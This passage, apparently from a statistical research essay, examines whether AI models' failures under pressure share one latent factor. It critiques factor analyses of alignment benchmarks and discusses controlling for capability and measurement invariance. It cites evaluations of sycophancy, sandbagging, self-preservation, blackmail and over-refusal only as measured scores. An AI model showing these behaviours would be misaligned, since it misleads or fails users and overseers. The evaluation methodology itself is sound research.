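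The paper shows the full set of correlations only as a heatmap, but multiplying two measures' loadings gives a rough estimate of their correlation. The estimated correlations among sycophancy, boundary erosion and goal stability are about 0.80, and each of the three correlates with consistency at about 0.63. Instruction hierarchy's estimated correlations with the other four are only 0.30 to 0.39. The paper lists the five highest correlations, and the estimates for those are 0.01 to 0.12 too low.

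The results for constraint override give the least support to a single instability factor. Its two nearest proxies have very different loadings, and their estimated correlation is only 0.38. With 24 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.68, so the correlation could be moderate or absent. Noise may partly explain these results, since instruction hierarchy and the other two robustness behaviours share only 75 scenarios.

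Petrova and Burden treat self-preservation as the exception to the general factor because it loads at −0.113. They take this to mean that better-aligned models show less self-preserving behaviour. But their scoring guide gives a 5 to a model that supports keeping its own kill switch, so a high score means little self-preservation. Taken at face value, the negative loading would mean that better-aligned models are slightly more self-preserving. A more cautious reading is that the two are unrelated, because a correlation of −0.113 across 24 models has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.49 to 0.30.

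Some other loadings are probably low because the models scored near the maximum, which left little variation between them. Sandbagging (deliberately underperforming in tests) loads at 0.232 and evaluation awareness at 0.365, and the models averaged 4.83 out of 5 on both.

### What Cronbach's alpha can and can't show

Petrova and Burden also report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.978 as a sign that the 37 behaviours measure a common construct. Alpha estimates how reliable a total score is from the correlations among its parts. When every part is on the same scale, it depends only on the number of parts, k, and their mean correlation, r̄:

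α = k r̄ / (1 + (k − 1) r̄)

With 37 behaviours and a mean correlation of 0.54, this gives 19.98 / 20.44, or 0.978. The published alpha therefore provides no information beyond the mean correlation and the number of behaviours. Alpha also rises with the number of tests, even when they are only weakly related. OpenAI's 33 evaluations have a mean correlation of 0.107, but their alpha would be about 0.80, which many researchers consider good.

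Alpha can be high even when no factor is common to all the tests. Suppose 36 tests form two groups of 18, with correlations of 0.60 within each group and zero between them. The mean correlation is only 0.29, but alpha is still 0.94. A high alpha means that averaging the tests would give a repeatable number, but not that the number measures one thing.

The first component's share of the variance also largely reflects the mean correlation. If all 666 correlations were exactly 0.54, the first eigenvalue would be 1 + 36 × 0.54, or 20.4, which is 55% of the total. The positive correlations, the large first component, the parallel analysis and alpha all point to a strong factor whenever the average correlation is high. Their agreement, which Petrova and Burden cite as evidence that the factor is robust, is therefore weaker support than it seems.

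### A weaker pattern in OpenAI's models

The OpenAI analysis covers 13 of the company's models, from o3 to GPT-5.5, including small models and coding models. The 33 evaluations, some built by OpenAI and others by outside researchers, test things as different as moral reasoning, blackmail, cheating on programming tasks and health advice.

The mean correlation of 0.107 is small, since two tests with that correlation share only about 1% of their variance. To find out what chance would produce, OpenAI's researchers shuffled each evaluation's scores across the models 10,000 times. In 95% of the shuffles, the mean correlation was between −0.019 and 0.029, well below the observed value. The first component was also above its chance range.

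That comparison probably makes the pattern look more certain than it is, because shuffling treats the models as unrelated, but several are successive versions of the same model.

Some pairs of tests correlated strongly despite the lower average, including two measures of sycophancy and two measures of whether a model notices that a question can't be answered. The first component included tests of deception, factual accuracy, health advice and harmful sycophancy, among others. It seems to reflect honesty and accuracy more than resistance to pressure. Some of it may be capability, although part of the pattern remained after adjusting for capability.

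OpenAI's researchers then tested whether the component could predict results on evaluations left out of the analysis. They fitted it to 32 evaluations, used it to score the models, and correlated those scores with the models' results on the evaluation left out. Repeating this for every evaluation gave a mean correlation of 0.288, compared with a chance range of −0.098 to 0.097.

This sounds like independent confirmation, but a mean correlation of 0.107 is enough to produce it. If every pair of tests correlates at r, the correlation between one test and the average of k others is

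k r / √(k + k(k − 1) r)

For k = 32 and r = 0.107, the result is 0.29. Averaging many weakly related tests cancels much of their noise, so the average predicts another test better than any single test does. But a correlation of 0.288 leaves about 92% of the variance unexplained. The check also held out evaluations but not models, so it doesn't show how well the component would predict a new model's behaviour.

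Correlations across only a few models can be misleading. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. Across seven models, recognising harmless behaviour correlated at −0.64 with refusing harmful tasks, which suggested a trade-off. Across 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. A quarter of random draws of seven models from the 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5, either positive or negative.

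Wang and colleagues also ran a parallel analysis on five scores from the 18 models, and it kept no factors. The median correlation between benchmarks was 0.22. They consider the data too limited to support any claim about latent factors, so this result is not good evidence against a common factor either.

### Item response theory and a three-factor answer

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had enough models to properly compare different numbers of factors. Five of their benchmarks test whether a model refuses harmful requests. The others test whether it answers harmless requests that look harmful, handles health requests appropriately in context, and answers truthfully.

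Instead of using pass rates, they estimated each model's ability on each benchmark with item response theory, a set of statistical methods developed for human exams. These methods take account of differences between questions. The version used here gives the probability that a model passes a question as

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model passes half the time. The discrimination, a, measures how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. If a model's ability is 1 and the difficulty is 0, the model passes 88% of the time when a is 2, but only 62% when a is 0.5.

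Item response theory could also help in tests of yielding. These tests drop the questions that a model gets wrong at baseline, so each model is scored on a different set. The theory's ability estimates account for the difficulty of the questions each model answered, so they stay on a common scale.

The method usually needs many more test-takers than there are language models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves and checked whether the 25 most discriminating questions in one half also discriminated in the other. With ordinary estimation, those questions kept only 28% of their discrimination on one benchmark and 38% on another. Adding assumptions that rule out extreme values raised these figures to 68% and 76%. Someone testing 24 models would need such assumptions even more.

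The researchers ran a common factor analysis on the estimates for 134 models on eight benchmarks, allowing the factors to correlate.

| Number of factors | Variance explained | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| One | 47% | RMSEA 0.32 |
| Two | 69% | CFI 0.88 |
| Three | 77% | CFI 0.97 |

A single factor fits very badly, even allowing for how closely related many of the models are. Four developers supplied 88 of the 192 models in the full collection. The published RMSEA implies a χ² of about 292 with 20 degrees of freedom. If the 134 models provided only as much information as 30 independent ones, χ² would still be about 64, twice the value needed to reject one factor at the 5% level.

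The choice between two and three factors is less clear. CFI and one form of parallel analysis support three. Another form of parallel analysis supports two, as does BIC for a model fitted directly to the individual questions. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use three factors to describe the results but regard "at least two" as the robust conclusion.

### Factors that match the scoring method

The three factors are refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. They separate the benchmarks even more closely by how the replies were scored than by subject.

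| Factor | Benchmark | What it tests | How replies are scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | AI judge |
| | SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | AI judge |
| | AHB | Refusing harmful requests | AI judge |
| | OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests | AI judge |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | Answering truthfully | Small model that compares answers with references |
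| | Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Trained classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | String matching |
| | Health-ORSC | Handling health requests in context | String matching |

The contextual harm factor is the most doubtful. It consists of AdvBench and Health-ORSC, which correlate at 0.58 and are the only benchmarks scored by string matching, a search for set phrases. String matching could misclassify a model's refusals on both benchmarks if the model refuses in unusual words, which would make the scores correlate even if the behaviours were unrelated. AdvBench belongs by subject with the three benchmarks that test refusal of harmful requests, whereas the paper that introduced Health-ORSC describes it as a test of over-refusal.

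Do-Not-Answer also tests refusal of harmful requests, but it groups with TruthfulQA. Their scoring methods are not identical, but neither uses a general AI judge or string matching. So two of the five tests of harmful requests group separately from the other three, each with a benchmark that has a different purpose but a similar kind of scoring.

The scoring method can't explain the whole pattern, because refusal strictness and contextual harm correlate at 0.65 even though they are scored differently. The next step is to have the AI judge rescore the AdvBench and Health-ORSC replies. If both benchmarks then load on the refusal strictness factor, the third factor reflected the scoring method.

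Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, found a similar problem in a larger collection of 56 benchmarks and 53 models. Benchmarks meant to measure the same safety concept often correlated weakly, with some correlations near or below zero. For the benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, they tested whether the correlation between two benchmarks depended more on a shared concept or a shared scoring format. When they used three format categories, the coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. When they distinguished only whether an AI judge did the scoring, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and the concept coefficient fell to −0.058.

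These coefficients may overstate the effect of scoring. AI judges are more common in tests of refusal than in tests of reasoning, so the effect of scoring is hard to separate from differences in what the tests measure. A multiple-choice version of a refusal benchmark gives clearer evidence that format matters, because its model rankings were closer to those on other multiple-choice tests than to those on refusal tests with written replies.

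### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they tested different models. Petrova and Burden compared models from nine developers, and companies that keep their models closed scored 0.65 points higher on average than those that release them. Judging by the published scores, this difference accounts for nearly half of the variance in overall alignment. If some companies put much more effort into alignment training than others, scores for many behaviours will be correlated. A study of OpenAI's models alone excludes differences between companies.

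The intraclass correlation of 0.78 estimated earlier from Petrova and Burden's scores means that only about 22% of the variance in overall alignment lies within developers. If general alignment varied that little, and the variance specific to each behaviour stayed the same, a rough calculation shows that the mean correlation would fall from 0.54 to about 0.21. The four OpenAI models in their study vary more, with about two-thirds of the variance of the full set, which would give a mean correlation of about 0.44. Both figures are well above 0.107, so the choice of models is probably not the whole explanation.

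The choice of tests also affects how strongly scores correlate. Petrova and Burden's 37 behaviours include several near-duplicates, such as privacy and privacy protection, or deception and strategic deception, which correlate at 0.932. Each near-duplicate adds high correlations and gives its subject more weight in the first component. OpenAI's evaluations differ much more in format, grading and subject. Some may also distinguish poorly between 13 similar models, which would weaken the correlations too.

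A shared judge may have raised Petrova and Burden's correlations further, because it could react to a model's style in the same way on every behaviour. They had three AI judges score about 450 conversations and found almost no sign that Claude favoured Claude models, but this doesn't rule out a reaction to style. Although Claude's scores correlated at 0.84 with people's, their agreement about which problems were present was only 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is what one would expect if an overall impression drives the rating, but unclear criteria could have the same effect.

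The judge is unlikely to have created the whole factor. Its sensitivity to style would have to account for 54% of the variance in every score to produce a mean correlation of 0.54 by itself. Using different judges for different behaviours would show how much the judge contributed.

### What happens when over-refusal is included

The studies also differ in how they treat over-refusal. None of Petrova and Burden's 37 behaviours is specifically about refusing harmless requests, so a model that is cautious about everything could do well on harmful content, privacy and boundary erosion at once. The scoring guide calls for helpful replies, which limits this effect but doesn't measure it.

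When a study includes over-refusal, some correlations are strongly negative. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89 with each other, but between −0.67 and −0.77 with OR-Bench-Hard, where a high score means the model answers harmless requests. Desai and colleagues also found that models with better refusal scores tend to have worse over-refusal scores.

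The average correlation hides this pattern. HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard all measure how readily a model refuses, but OR-Bench-Hard gives higher scores for refusing less. Their average correlation is therefore −0.18, and it changes to 0.78 when OR-Bench-Hard is reversed so that a high score means refusing more. The mean across all eight benchmarks is 0.10, close to OpenAI's 0.107, but it combines strong positive and strong negative correlations, so it doesn't show that the benchmarks are nearly unrelated.

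A negative loading is consistent with a single factor, because the product rule also works with negative numbers. But a single factor can't explain why the refusal and truthfulness factors correlate at only 0.01. The negative loading does change what the factor means. A factor that raises both justified and unjustified refusals is a tendency to refuse, and having more of it is not simply better.

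The same issue arises when models judge safety. Wang and colleagues point out that a model that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.690 on the main metric of R-Judge, a benchmark in which models decide whether an agent's actions were safe. Five of the 21 real models scored lower, although all five could tell safe from unsafe actions to some extent.

These results strengthen the case for measuring over-refusal as a separate variable in a study of instability. The study also needs a separate measure of whether models accept valid corrections, because if resisting a false claim and rejecting a valid correction load on the same factor, that factor is closer to stubbornness than to stability.

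### How much the tests reveal about yielding

All eight of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' benchmarks use a single request and a single reply, and Desai and colleagues left out longer conversations to save computing time. These studies measure how often a model refuses at first, not whether it keeps refusing. A model that refuses 95% of harmful requests but drops half of those refusals when the user insists would look safer on a single-turn benchmark than one that refuses 80% and keeps refusing them all, even though it is less stable.

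Petrova and Burden's longer conversations come closer to testing instability, but each one gets a single score at the end. A model that polishes the bad business pitch immediately can score as low as one that objects twice and then gives in, even though only the second has abandoned a position. The boundary erosion scenarios have a different limitation. The example in the paper starts with harmless questions about passwords and gradually turns into breaking into someone else's account, so the model has no initial refusal to drop.

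Evidence on how sycophancy relates to other behaviours is also limited. Sycophancy loads strongly on Petrova and Burden's general factor, and harmful sycophancy contributes to OpenAI's first component, but Fonseca Rivera and colleagues didn't include it. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) found that sycophancy shared a factor with narcissism and power-seeking. Its data points were altered versions of three models, though, so the result is more about which behaviours change together within a model than about how released models differ.

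Petrova and Burden's scenarios could be adapted to measure yielding directly. In the business pitch, the user pushes back only if the model has first pointed out the problem, so the model always holds a sound position before the pushback. A tester could rerun similar scenarios, keep only the conversations in which the user pushes back, and count how many end with the model giving in. Doing the same with refusals and standing instructions would produce scores for at least three of the four behaviours on the same models.

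## Separating instability from general capability

A factor shared by all four behaviours might just be general capability. A weak model may accept a user's false claim because it doesn't know the right answer. It may drop a standing instruction because it handles long conversations badly, and contradict its own premises because it reasons badly. It may also fail to notice that a reworded request is the one it refused earlier. Stronger models would then do better on all four tests, and the scores would correlate even if resistance to pressure had no effect on them.

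Capability is a serious rival explanation because many different tests of it rank models similarly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared how 17 capability benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones. Because the rankings are so similar, the group summarises each model's capability in a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

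### Factor analyses of capability tests

The first factor analyses of capability reached different conclusions about whether it is one thing. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found three factors: comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (here, predicting ordinary text). Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found a strong general factor and a smaller one for knowledge and reading. They had worried that near-copies of the same models would distort the result, but the results were very similar across samples of 591, 1,599 and 2,415 models.

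Later studies also find one large factor, sometimes alongside smaller ones. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analysed ten widely used benchmarks. Using parallel analysis, they kept a single factor, on which every benchmark loaded above 0.76. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found an even more dominant first component in five benchmarks. Kearns used parallel analysis on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult puzzles, and kept five factors, one much larger than the rest.

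| Study | Models | Tests | Factors | Share of variance explained by the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three | 33% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | A general factor and one smaller factor | 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | One | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | One | 90% (component) |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Five | 72% of the variance the factors share |

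The percentages are not strictly comparable. Krakauer's comes from a principal component, which includes noise as well as common variance. Kearns's is a share of the variance that the five factors explain together, so it would be lower as a share of the total variance.

### Why the number of factors differs

The choice of tests explains part of the disagreement. In Burnell and colleagues' study, the language modelling factor came from tasks that measure how well a model predicts text, while most of the other tasks were scored on the model's answers to questions. The factor may therefore partly reflect how the tasks were scored. The choice of models also helped to make language modelling a separate factor. Some models had been trained to follow instructions and others had not, and this training correlated at 0.44 with the reasoning factor but at −0.50 with the language modelling factor. A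 sample of modern chat assistants would not show that contrast, because all of them have been trained this way.

Haznitrama and colleagues' ten benchmarks are much more alike, since all are standard measures of how capable a model is. The researchers also adapted three tests from human neuropsychology and gave them to ten models. The average score on these tests correlated at 0.86 with the average on standard benchmarks, but one of them, a set of visual pattern puzzles, correlated at only 0.09. The 0.09 figure is very imprecise because it comes from so few models, but it suggests that a wider range of tests could reveal more factors.

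Pooling models from different years also strengthens the general factor, as it can for tests of behaviour. Krakauer's 19 models range from Llama 2 70B Chat, released in July 2023, to later models such as o1-preview and DeepSeek R1. When Krakauer removed each benchmark's linear trend over release date, the mean correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. The same adjustment would let researchers testing instability keep models from several years instead of analysing a single year.

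The "fall" in Krakauer's title is less certain. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards. Krakauer suggests that specialised reasoning models broke up the general factor, but acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm this. If four models had unrelated scores on four benchmarks, the first component would still explain about 60% of the variance on average. When Krakauer added models one at a time instead of splitting them into periods, the first component stayed above 90% throughout.

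Sample size and the rule for keeping factors also affect how many factors a study finds. With 4,395 models, Kearns could detect minor factors that a study of 24 could not distinguish from noise. Burnell and colleagues chose three factors by the Hull method, which balances a solution's fit against its simplicity. Their solution still fitted poorly, with a CFI of 0.70 and an RMSEA of 0.26.

Even the scale of the scores can change the result. Kearns suspected that the dominant factor was really model size, the number of adjustable values, or parameters. He rescaled the scores to allow for the S-shaped relation between size and performance, then fitted a version in which size influences the factors. The largest factor's share fell from 72% to 41%, and the next two explained 36% and 14%. Nearly all of this change came from the rescaling, because rescaling the scores without including size gave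 41%, 37% and 14%.

This result matters for tests of instability because failure rates bunch together near 0% and 100%, much as models' scores do near chance and near 100%. Kearns's rescaling stretches the differences among scores at each of those extremes. A tester can similarly convert failure rates to log-odds and repeat the factor analysis. If raw rates give one factor and log-odds give three, the number of factors depends on the scale and isn't yet a finding about the models.

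### Partial correlation

The simplest way to control for capability is to calculate a partial correlation, the correlation between two behaviours after removing what each shares with a third variable. If r₁₂ is the correlation between the behaviours, and r₁c and r₂c are their correlations with capability, then

partial correlation = (r₁₂ − r₁c × r₂c) / √((1 − r₁c²)(1 − r₂c²))

Suppose resistance to sycophancy and resistance to refusal erosion correlate at 0.55, and each correlates at 0.72 with capability. The partial correlation controlling for capability is (0.55 − 0.72 × 0.72) / (1 − 0.72²), or about 0.07. Capability therefore accounts for almost all of a correlation that would otherwise look like good evidence of a common weakness. The result is the same if the scores count failures, because both correlations with capability become −0.72 and their product doesn't change.

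The numerator applies the product rule with capability as the factor. If capability is all that two behaviours have in common, their correlation equals the product of their correlations with capability, and the numerator is zero. Predicting each behaviour from capability with a regression and correlating the prediction errors gives the same result as the full formula. A positive result means that models that are steadier than their capability predicts on one test tend to be so on the other. Wang and colleagues did this with ranks instead of raw scores, which limits the influence of outlying models.

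A small partial correlation doesn't prove that the behaviours are unrelated. With 24 independent models, the 95% confidence interval for a partial correlation of 0.07 runs from about −0.36 to 0.47, so a moderate relationship could remain.

Measurement error creates the opposite risk, that the control removes too little. Suppose two behaviours each correlate at 0.80 with a model's true capability and share nothing else, so they correlate with each other at 0.64. If the capability score has a reliability of 0.80, it will correlate with each behaviour at only about 0.72, and the partial correlation between the behaviours will be 0.26 instead of zero. A tester could mistake this remainder for an instability factor. Averaging several capability tests makes the score more reliable. With enough models, adding capability to the factor analysis as a second factor with several indicators of its own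 is better, because the analysis can then estimate the measurement error.

Model size is a poor substitute for a capability score. In Kearns's data, size explained between 12% and 52% of the variance in performance, depending on the task. Removing the part of each score that size predicted reduced the mean correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. These were all capability tasks, so most of what they had in common remained after controlling for size. A study of instability that controlled only for size would similarly leave much of the influence of capability in its scores.

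The capability score must also come from separate tests. Treating the first component of the instability scores as capability and subtracting it forces many of the remaining correlations to be negative. When Krakauer removed the first component from five benchmarks, the ten remaining correlations averaged −0.24, and seven were negative. He interprets this pattern as specialised abilities that the general factor had hidden. However, the five benchmarks had almost equal weights in the component, so each model's remaining scores must add up to roughly zero. With five scores of similar variance, that alone produces a mean correlation of −0.25. The negative average is therefore uninformative, although the pattern of individual correlations may still be informative.

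### Safety scores after the control

To check whether their general alignment factor was really capability, Petrova and Burden correlated it with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Across 19 models, the correlation was 0.72, so the two share about 52% of their variance. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.39 to 0.88, or about 16% to 78% shared variance.

This 0.72 is less damaging than the 0.72 in the worked example because it is the correlation between capability and the factor, not between capability and each behaviour. Each behaviour should correlate less with capability than the factor does, because it also has variance of its own. If all 37 behaviours loaded equally and capability were related to them only through the factor, each would correlate with capability at about 0.53. Removing capability would then reduce the mean correlation between behaviours from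 0.54 to about 0.36, or to 0.50 or 0.20 at the ends of the confidence interval for the 0.72. So capability probably explains a substantial part of this factor but not all of it.

The pattern was much weaker in OpenAI's models, even before controlling for capability. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, the mean correlation between alignment tests was 0.107, and controlling for capability reportedly reduced it to 0.063. If so, about two-fifths of the mean correlation was shared with capability.

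Wang and colleagues' audit of agent benchmarks provides the most detailed results for individual pairs of tests. Their capability score combined two tests of knowledge, MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). They compared the safety benchmarks with two other tests, one of resistance to jailbreaks and one of whether a model avoided blackmail and leaking secrets in fictional scenarios. The table shows the partial correlations, controlling for capability.

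| Benchmark | Resisting jailbreaks | Avoiding blackmail and leaks |
|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm (not carrying out harmful tasks) | 0.72 | 0.13 |
| InjecAgent (ignoring instructions planted in data) | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| R-Judge (recognising harmless behaviour) | −0.11 | 0.37 |

Only the correlation between AgentHarm and jailbreak resistance is clearly above zero. When Wang and colleagues resampled whole developers, its 95% interval ran from 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests measure whether a model helps with something harmful, so the correlation is better evidence that they measure the same behaviour than that safety is a single construct. Controlling for capability also could remove little of this correlation, because capability correlated at only 0.08 with jailbreak resistance. The other five correlations are too imprecise to show whether a weaker common factor exists.

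The audit also compared models from the same developer, using the six developers that had at least four models. More capable models were not consistently safer. The correlation between capability and safety was positive for some developers and negative for others, and averaged −0.14 for avoiding blackmail and leaks and 0.26 for resisting jailbreaks. These averages are rough because each developer had few models, often similar in capability. They also don't show whether different kinds of safety are correlated within a developer.

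How a test is scored can affect its correlation with capability as much as what it tests. Across 20 models, MMLU scores correlated at 0.76 with R-Judge's main metric, which gives credit for spotting unsafe actions, but at only 0.16 with the share of harmless cases that a model correctly recognised. The second correlation had been 0.85 in the first nine models, which again shows that small samples can be misleading.

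### More capable models can be less stable

Capability doesn't always make a model safer. In *Safetywashing*, their term for presenting progress in capability as progress in safety, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave the first systematic evidence on how the two are related. They scored 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, took the first component as a capability score, and correlated it with a range of safety benchmarks, all scored so that higher meant safer.

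Some of the benchmarks were barely distinguishable from capability tests. The correlation with capability was 0.82 for ETHICS, which tests whether a model recognises everyday moral considerations, and 0.81 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether it avoids common misconceptions. The capability benchmarks themselves correlated at 0.675 on average. For sycophancy the correlation was −0.67, so more capable models tended to be more sycophantic. It was nearly the same, −0.66, for models without chat training.

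The negative result may partly reflect an ability the test required. The test measured how often a model repeated the user's preferred answer, which a model can't do without first working out what that answer is. The sample included very small models, such as one with half a billion parameters, and some of them may have seemed independent because they didn't recognize which answer the user preferred.

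The relationship looks different in Petrova and Burden's newer models. Resistance to sycophancy loaded at 0.885 on their general factor, and that factor correlated at 0.72 with capability. Multiplying the two gives a rough estimate of 0.64 for the correlation between capability and resistance to sycophancy, almost the reverse of the 2024 result. The tests differed as well as the models, so this doesn't establish that the relationship changed over time. Either way, a tester can't apply a capability correction from an older study to new data.

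The relationship with capability can change between samples even when the test stays the same. In Wang and colleagues' original 21 models, capability correlated at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks. Among 19 models they added later, the correlation was 0.07.

A negative relationship between capability and one of the behaviours can also hide a common factor. Suppose capability correlates at −0.5 with resistance to sycophancy and at 0.5 with keeping to standing instructions, and the two behaviours don't correlate. The partial correlation between them, controlling for capability, is (0 + 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or 0.33. Among equally capable models, those that resist sycophancy more also tend to keep to their instructions more, but differences in capability cancel this out in the raw correlation. A tester should therefore calculate partial correlations even when the raw correlations are near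 zero.

### When stability is partly a skill

The main objection to controlling for capability is that it may remove part of the construct itself. Resisting a false claim is easier for a model that can check the claim. In Yang and colleagues' logic puzzles, models gave in about ten times as often when they couldn't solve the puzzle. Keeping a long plan consistent with a fact from the beginning also takes skill. If stability consists partly of skills like these, controlling for capability leaves only the part unrelated to skill, which may not be the part a developer or user cares about most.

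The objection is strongest for reasoning drift and constraint override, because avoiding them depends on keeping track of information. It is weaker for refusal erosion, because a model that has just refused to write a forged reference presumably understands the request and needs no further reasoning ability to refuse again.

How well controlling for capability works depends on the test. A test of academic knowledge may miss the skills that matter in a long conversation, so controlling for it removes too little. A test of how well a model remembers and uses details from a long conversation measures those skills more directly, but it may overlap so much with constraint override that controlling for it removes the behaviour under study. Repeating the analysis with each kind of test separately shows how much the conclusion depends on the choice.

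The training that makes a model stable may also make it more capable. OpenAI's researchers trained two models with the same amount of computing, but used 5% of one model's training to reward traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. That model did better on 44 of 53 alignment and benefit tests. It also scored 4.7 percentage points higher on GPQA and 7.1 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering. If developers vary in how much they use such training, capability and alignment scores will correlate across models partly because the same training improves both. Controlling for capability would then remove some of the effect of alignment training. This single experiment at one company shows that the problem can occur, but it doesn't show how common it is.

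Capability might affect each behaviour separately, or it might improve a general stability factor that affects all four. The correlations can give some indication of which is happening. If capability works through the general factor, each behaviour's correlation with capability should equal its loading multiplied by the factor's correlation with capability. In matrix A, the loadings fall from 0.8 for sycophancy to 0.5 for reasoning drift. If the factor correlates at 0.6 with capability, the four behaviours should correlate with capability at 0.48, 0.42, 0.36 and 0.30, in the same order as their loadings.

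In this case, controlling for capability weakens the factor without removing it. For example, the correlation between sycophancy and refusal erosion falls from 0.56 to 0.45. If the order were reversed, with capability most closely related to reasoning drift and hardly related to sycophancy, capability would have to be affecting at least some behaviours directly. With 24 models, only large departures from the expected pattern would be detectable.

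Testers can also reduce the influence of ability before calculating any correlations. In tests of sycophancy, dropping the questions that a model gets wrong at baseline already does some of this. For reasoning drift, testers could match task difficulty to each model so that every model succeeds about 90% of the time when the task is short, then measure how much worse it does when the task is long. This removes differences in basic competence but keeps differences in the ability to stay consistent. Because the models then face different tasks, testers have to check that harder tasks don't also create more opportunities to drift.

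A study should report the correlations both with and without controlling for general capability. The raw correlations show how well one test predicts another, which is what a buyer comparing models needs to know. The partial correlations show whether the behaviours share anything that a capability test would have missed. If the raw correlations are high but the partial ones are reliably close to zero, there is no reason to introduce a new construct called instability, and the buyer could look at an existing capability ranking instead.

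### Safety training is a different explanation

A factor that remains after controlling for general capability could still come from how much effort each developer puts into safety training. More capable models often come from companies with more money, which may also spend more on safety, but a company can build a very capable model and do little to make it resist pressure.

Controlling for capability removes only the part of safety training's effect that correlates with capability. Suppose a developer's investment in safety training correlates at 0.6 with each behaviour and at 0.5 with capability, and capability itself has no effect on the behaviours. Two behaviours will then correlate at 0.36, and each will correlate with capability at 0.30. Their partial correlation controlling for capability is 0.27 / 0.91, or about 0.30, which is only slightly below 0.36 even though safety training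 explains the whole correlation.

In Petrova and Burden's results, Mistral's three models scored between 2.92 and 3.16 out of 5, while Anthropic's three scored between 4.33 and 4.66. Mistral Large 3 scored lowest of all. If it is more capable than the company's small and medium models, as the names imply, capability doesn't explain the order of Mistral's scores. Petrova and Burden acknowledge that their factor could arise because developers apply similar training to many behaviours at once.

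Wang and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. After they adjusted for capability, differences between developers were still associated with roughly 34% of the variation in how models ranked on avoiding blackmail and leaks, and 57% on resisting jailbreaks. Safety training is a plausible reason, but the audit can't isolate its effect because developers also differ in their data and training methods, and the two knowledge tests may have missed other kinds of capability.

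Controlling for safety training directly is difficult because developers rarely publish how much they do or what it covers. One indirect method is to subtract each developer's average from its models' scores, then correlate the differences. This removes whatever is constant across a developer's models, including a general commitment to safety training, but not changes in that training from one model to the next. It also reduces the amount of usable data, which is a problem in a small study. Of the 24 models from nine developers that Petrova and Burden tested, three were their developer's only model and would drop out. The other 21 would provide only 15 independent differences, because the differences within each of the six remaining developers must sum to zero.

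## Checking that scores mean the same across model families

A developer's models can score well because they are steadier or because the test happens to suit them. Subtracting each developer's average removes both differences. To keep the differences in steadiness, a tester needs evidence that a given score means the same thing in every model family. Psychologists call this measurement invariance, and they check it before comparing groups, such as native and non-native speakers who take the same test.

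### Three levels of invariance

The equation x = λf + e describes scores with an average of zero. Comparing families means going back to the original scale, which adds an intercept:

x = τ + λf + e

The intercept, τ (tau), is the expected score of a model whose level on the factor is zero. Each family could have its own intercept and loading, λ. *Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) gives a strict definition from the psychometrician William Meredith, under which models with the same f should have the same distribution of scores regardless of family. Researchers usually test weaker conditions, each of which includes the ones above it in the table.

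| Level | What must match across families | What a tester can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which indicators load on which factors | The overall pattern, such as the number of factors |
| Metric | The loadings | How strongly the factor relates to something else, such as capability, in each family |
| Scalar | The intercepts | Average levels, such as whether one family is steadier than another |

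Metric invariance is enough for correlations within each family. A factor analysis that pools the families needs scalar invariance too, because pooled correlations also reflect differences between the families' averages.

### How a stock phrase can look like stability

Suppose families A and B are equally stable. The score is the percentage of conversations in which a model keeps refusing an improper request. The average model in each family does so 70% of the time, and one standard deviation on the factor is worth 10 points. B's developer has trained its models to open with "I'm not able to help with that" when a request looks doubtful, and they sometimes write this and then supply what the user wanted. A scoring program that searches for the phrase counts those replies as refusals. If this adds 12 points to every model in B, the two families follow different equations:

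family A: x = 70 + 10f + e

family B: x = 82 + 10f + e

B looks 12 points steadier than A. Even a model in B that is one standard deviation below average has an expected score of 72, which is better than A's average. Comparisons within B are still correct, because the loadings match and only the intercepts differ.

The phrase could also change the loading. If the program overlooks half of B's failures instead of adding a fixed 12 points, B's equation becomes x = 85 + 5f + e, and real differences between B's models look half as large as they are.

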